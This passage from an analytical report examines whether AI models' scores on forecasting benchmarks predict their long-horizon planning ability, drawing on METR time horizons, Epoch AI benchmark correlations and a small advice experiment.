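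The best-known measure of task length is the 50% time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours, so the measure can't currently rank the strongest systems.

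Sixteen hours is two working days, a very short time compared with a ten-year transport programme. Time may also be the wrong unit for some kinds of difficulty. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an online essay, questions whether the difficulty of persuading Vladimir Putin to end a war and the difficulty of factoring enormous numbers can both sensibly be measured in hours. A programmer might write the software for a road charge in a predictable number of weeks, but nobody can say how many hours it takes to persuade hostile shopkeepers to accept the charge.

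### Whether forecasting scores track planning

If good forecasters were also good planners, a forecasting record would be useful evidence of planning ability even though the two tasks differ. A limited search found no study that correlates models' scores on real-world forecasting benchmarks with their results in long business simulations or their METR time horizons.

In the advice experiment by Li and colleagues, ranking the four advisers by their ordinary forecasts in the game gives a correlation of −0.4 with the benefit of their advice. Ranking them by the study's overall index, which tracks real-world forecasting leaderboards fairly well, gives +0.6. With only four models, neither correlation is strong evidence. The benefits were also uncertain, because the 95% interval for each adviser's average gain included zero. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 had identical scores of 12.93 on Metaculus's FutureEval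 leaderboard, yet the benefit of Sol's advice in the game was about two points larger, with an interval from −0.11 to 4.33.

There are indirect reasons to expect forecasting and planning skill to be positively correlated. In its *benchmark correlations* analysis, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and nearly as high a correlation between benchmarks in different subjects. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* concludes that a single dimension of general capability dominates the scores. Models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at programming too, and whatever ability those skills share probably also helps with forecasting and planning.

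A high correlation between benchmarks can come from comparing very old models with very new ones. Epoch AI warns about this with the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank those two models in the same order. Rankings may differ much more among models released within a few months of each other.

Even if forecasting scores and planning ability both simply follow general capability, a safety assessor could learn something from rising scores about whether planning ability is growing over the years. The scores would be much less useful to a city choosing between two of this year's systems.

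Researchers could check whether forecasting scores add anything by removing the effect of general capability. If r is the correlation between forecasting and planning, and g and h are the correlations of forecasting and planning with general capability, the correlation that remains is

(r − gh) / √((1 − g²)(1 − h²))

With r at 0.73, g at 0.9 and h at 0.8, the result is only about 0.04, so someone who already knew a model's general capability would learn almost nothing about its planning from its forecasting record. These values are invented, but Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a general capability index and FutureEval scores across five models, so forecasting scores may contain little information beyond general capability. Epoch AI's own index couldn't provide the missing correlation. According to Epoch AI, it combines 59 benchmarks, including METR's time horizons but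 not ForecastBench, FutureEval, Prophet Arena or Vending-Bench.

### Forecasting as a necessary part of planning

Some researchers see a closer connection between forecasting and planning. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* describes a class of long tasks in which an agent must gather a lot of information, work out how a situation will develop and commit to a decision. It calls forecasting "the sharpest instance of this challenge". Bastani and colleagues likewise include causal reasoning among the skills that forecasting demands. If they are right, a system that gets better at forecasting is probably also getting better at planning.

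The expected value formula supports part of this argument, because it contains forecasts. If everything else about a planner stays the same, more accurate causal forecasts reduce the maximum loss from a bad choice. If System A's errors had both been below five points, it couldn't have picked the wrong scheme, because the true chances were ten points apart.

The other steps in the process, such as carrying out the plan, limit the benefit of better forecasts. Suppose a planner's forecasts let it pick a workable plan 90% of the time, and it carries out workable plans successfully 50% of the time. It then succeeds 45% of the time. Raising the first figure to 95% would increase its success rate to 47.5%, while raising the second to 60% would increase it to 54%. A system that already forecasts about as well as the best humans may gain more from better execution than from better forecasts.

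A planner can also use other methods instead of forecasts. A traveller who buys a fixed-price ticket doesn't need to predict next month's fares, and a programmer can run a test instead of predicting whether the code will work. Li and colleagues got better results by trying out plans in the game than by relying on the advisers' forecasts. An agent that can easily try a hundred ways of completing a task may succeed despite a poor forecasting record. A city has far fewer chances to experiment with a road charge, so it depends much more on forecasts.
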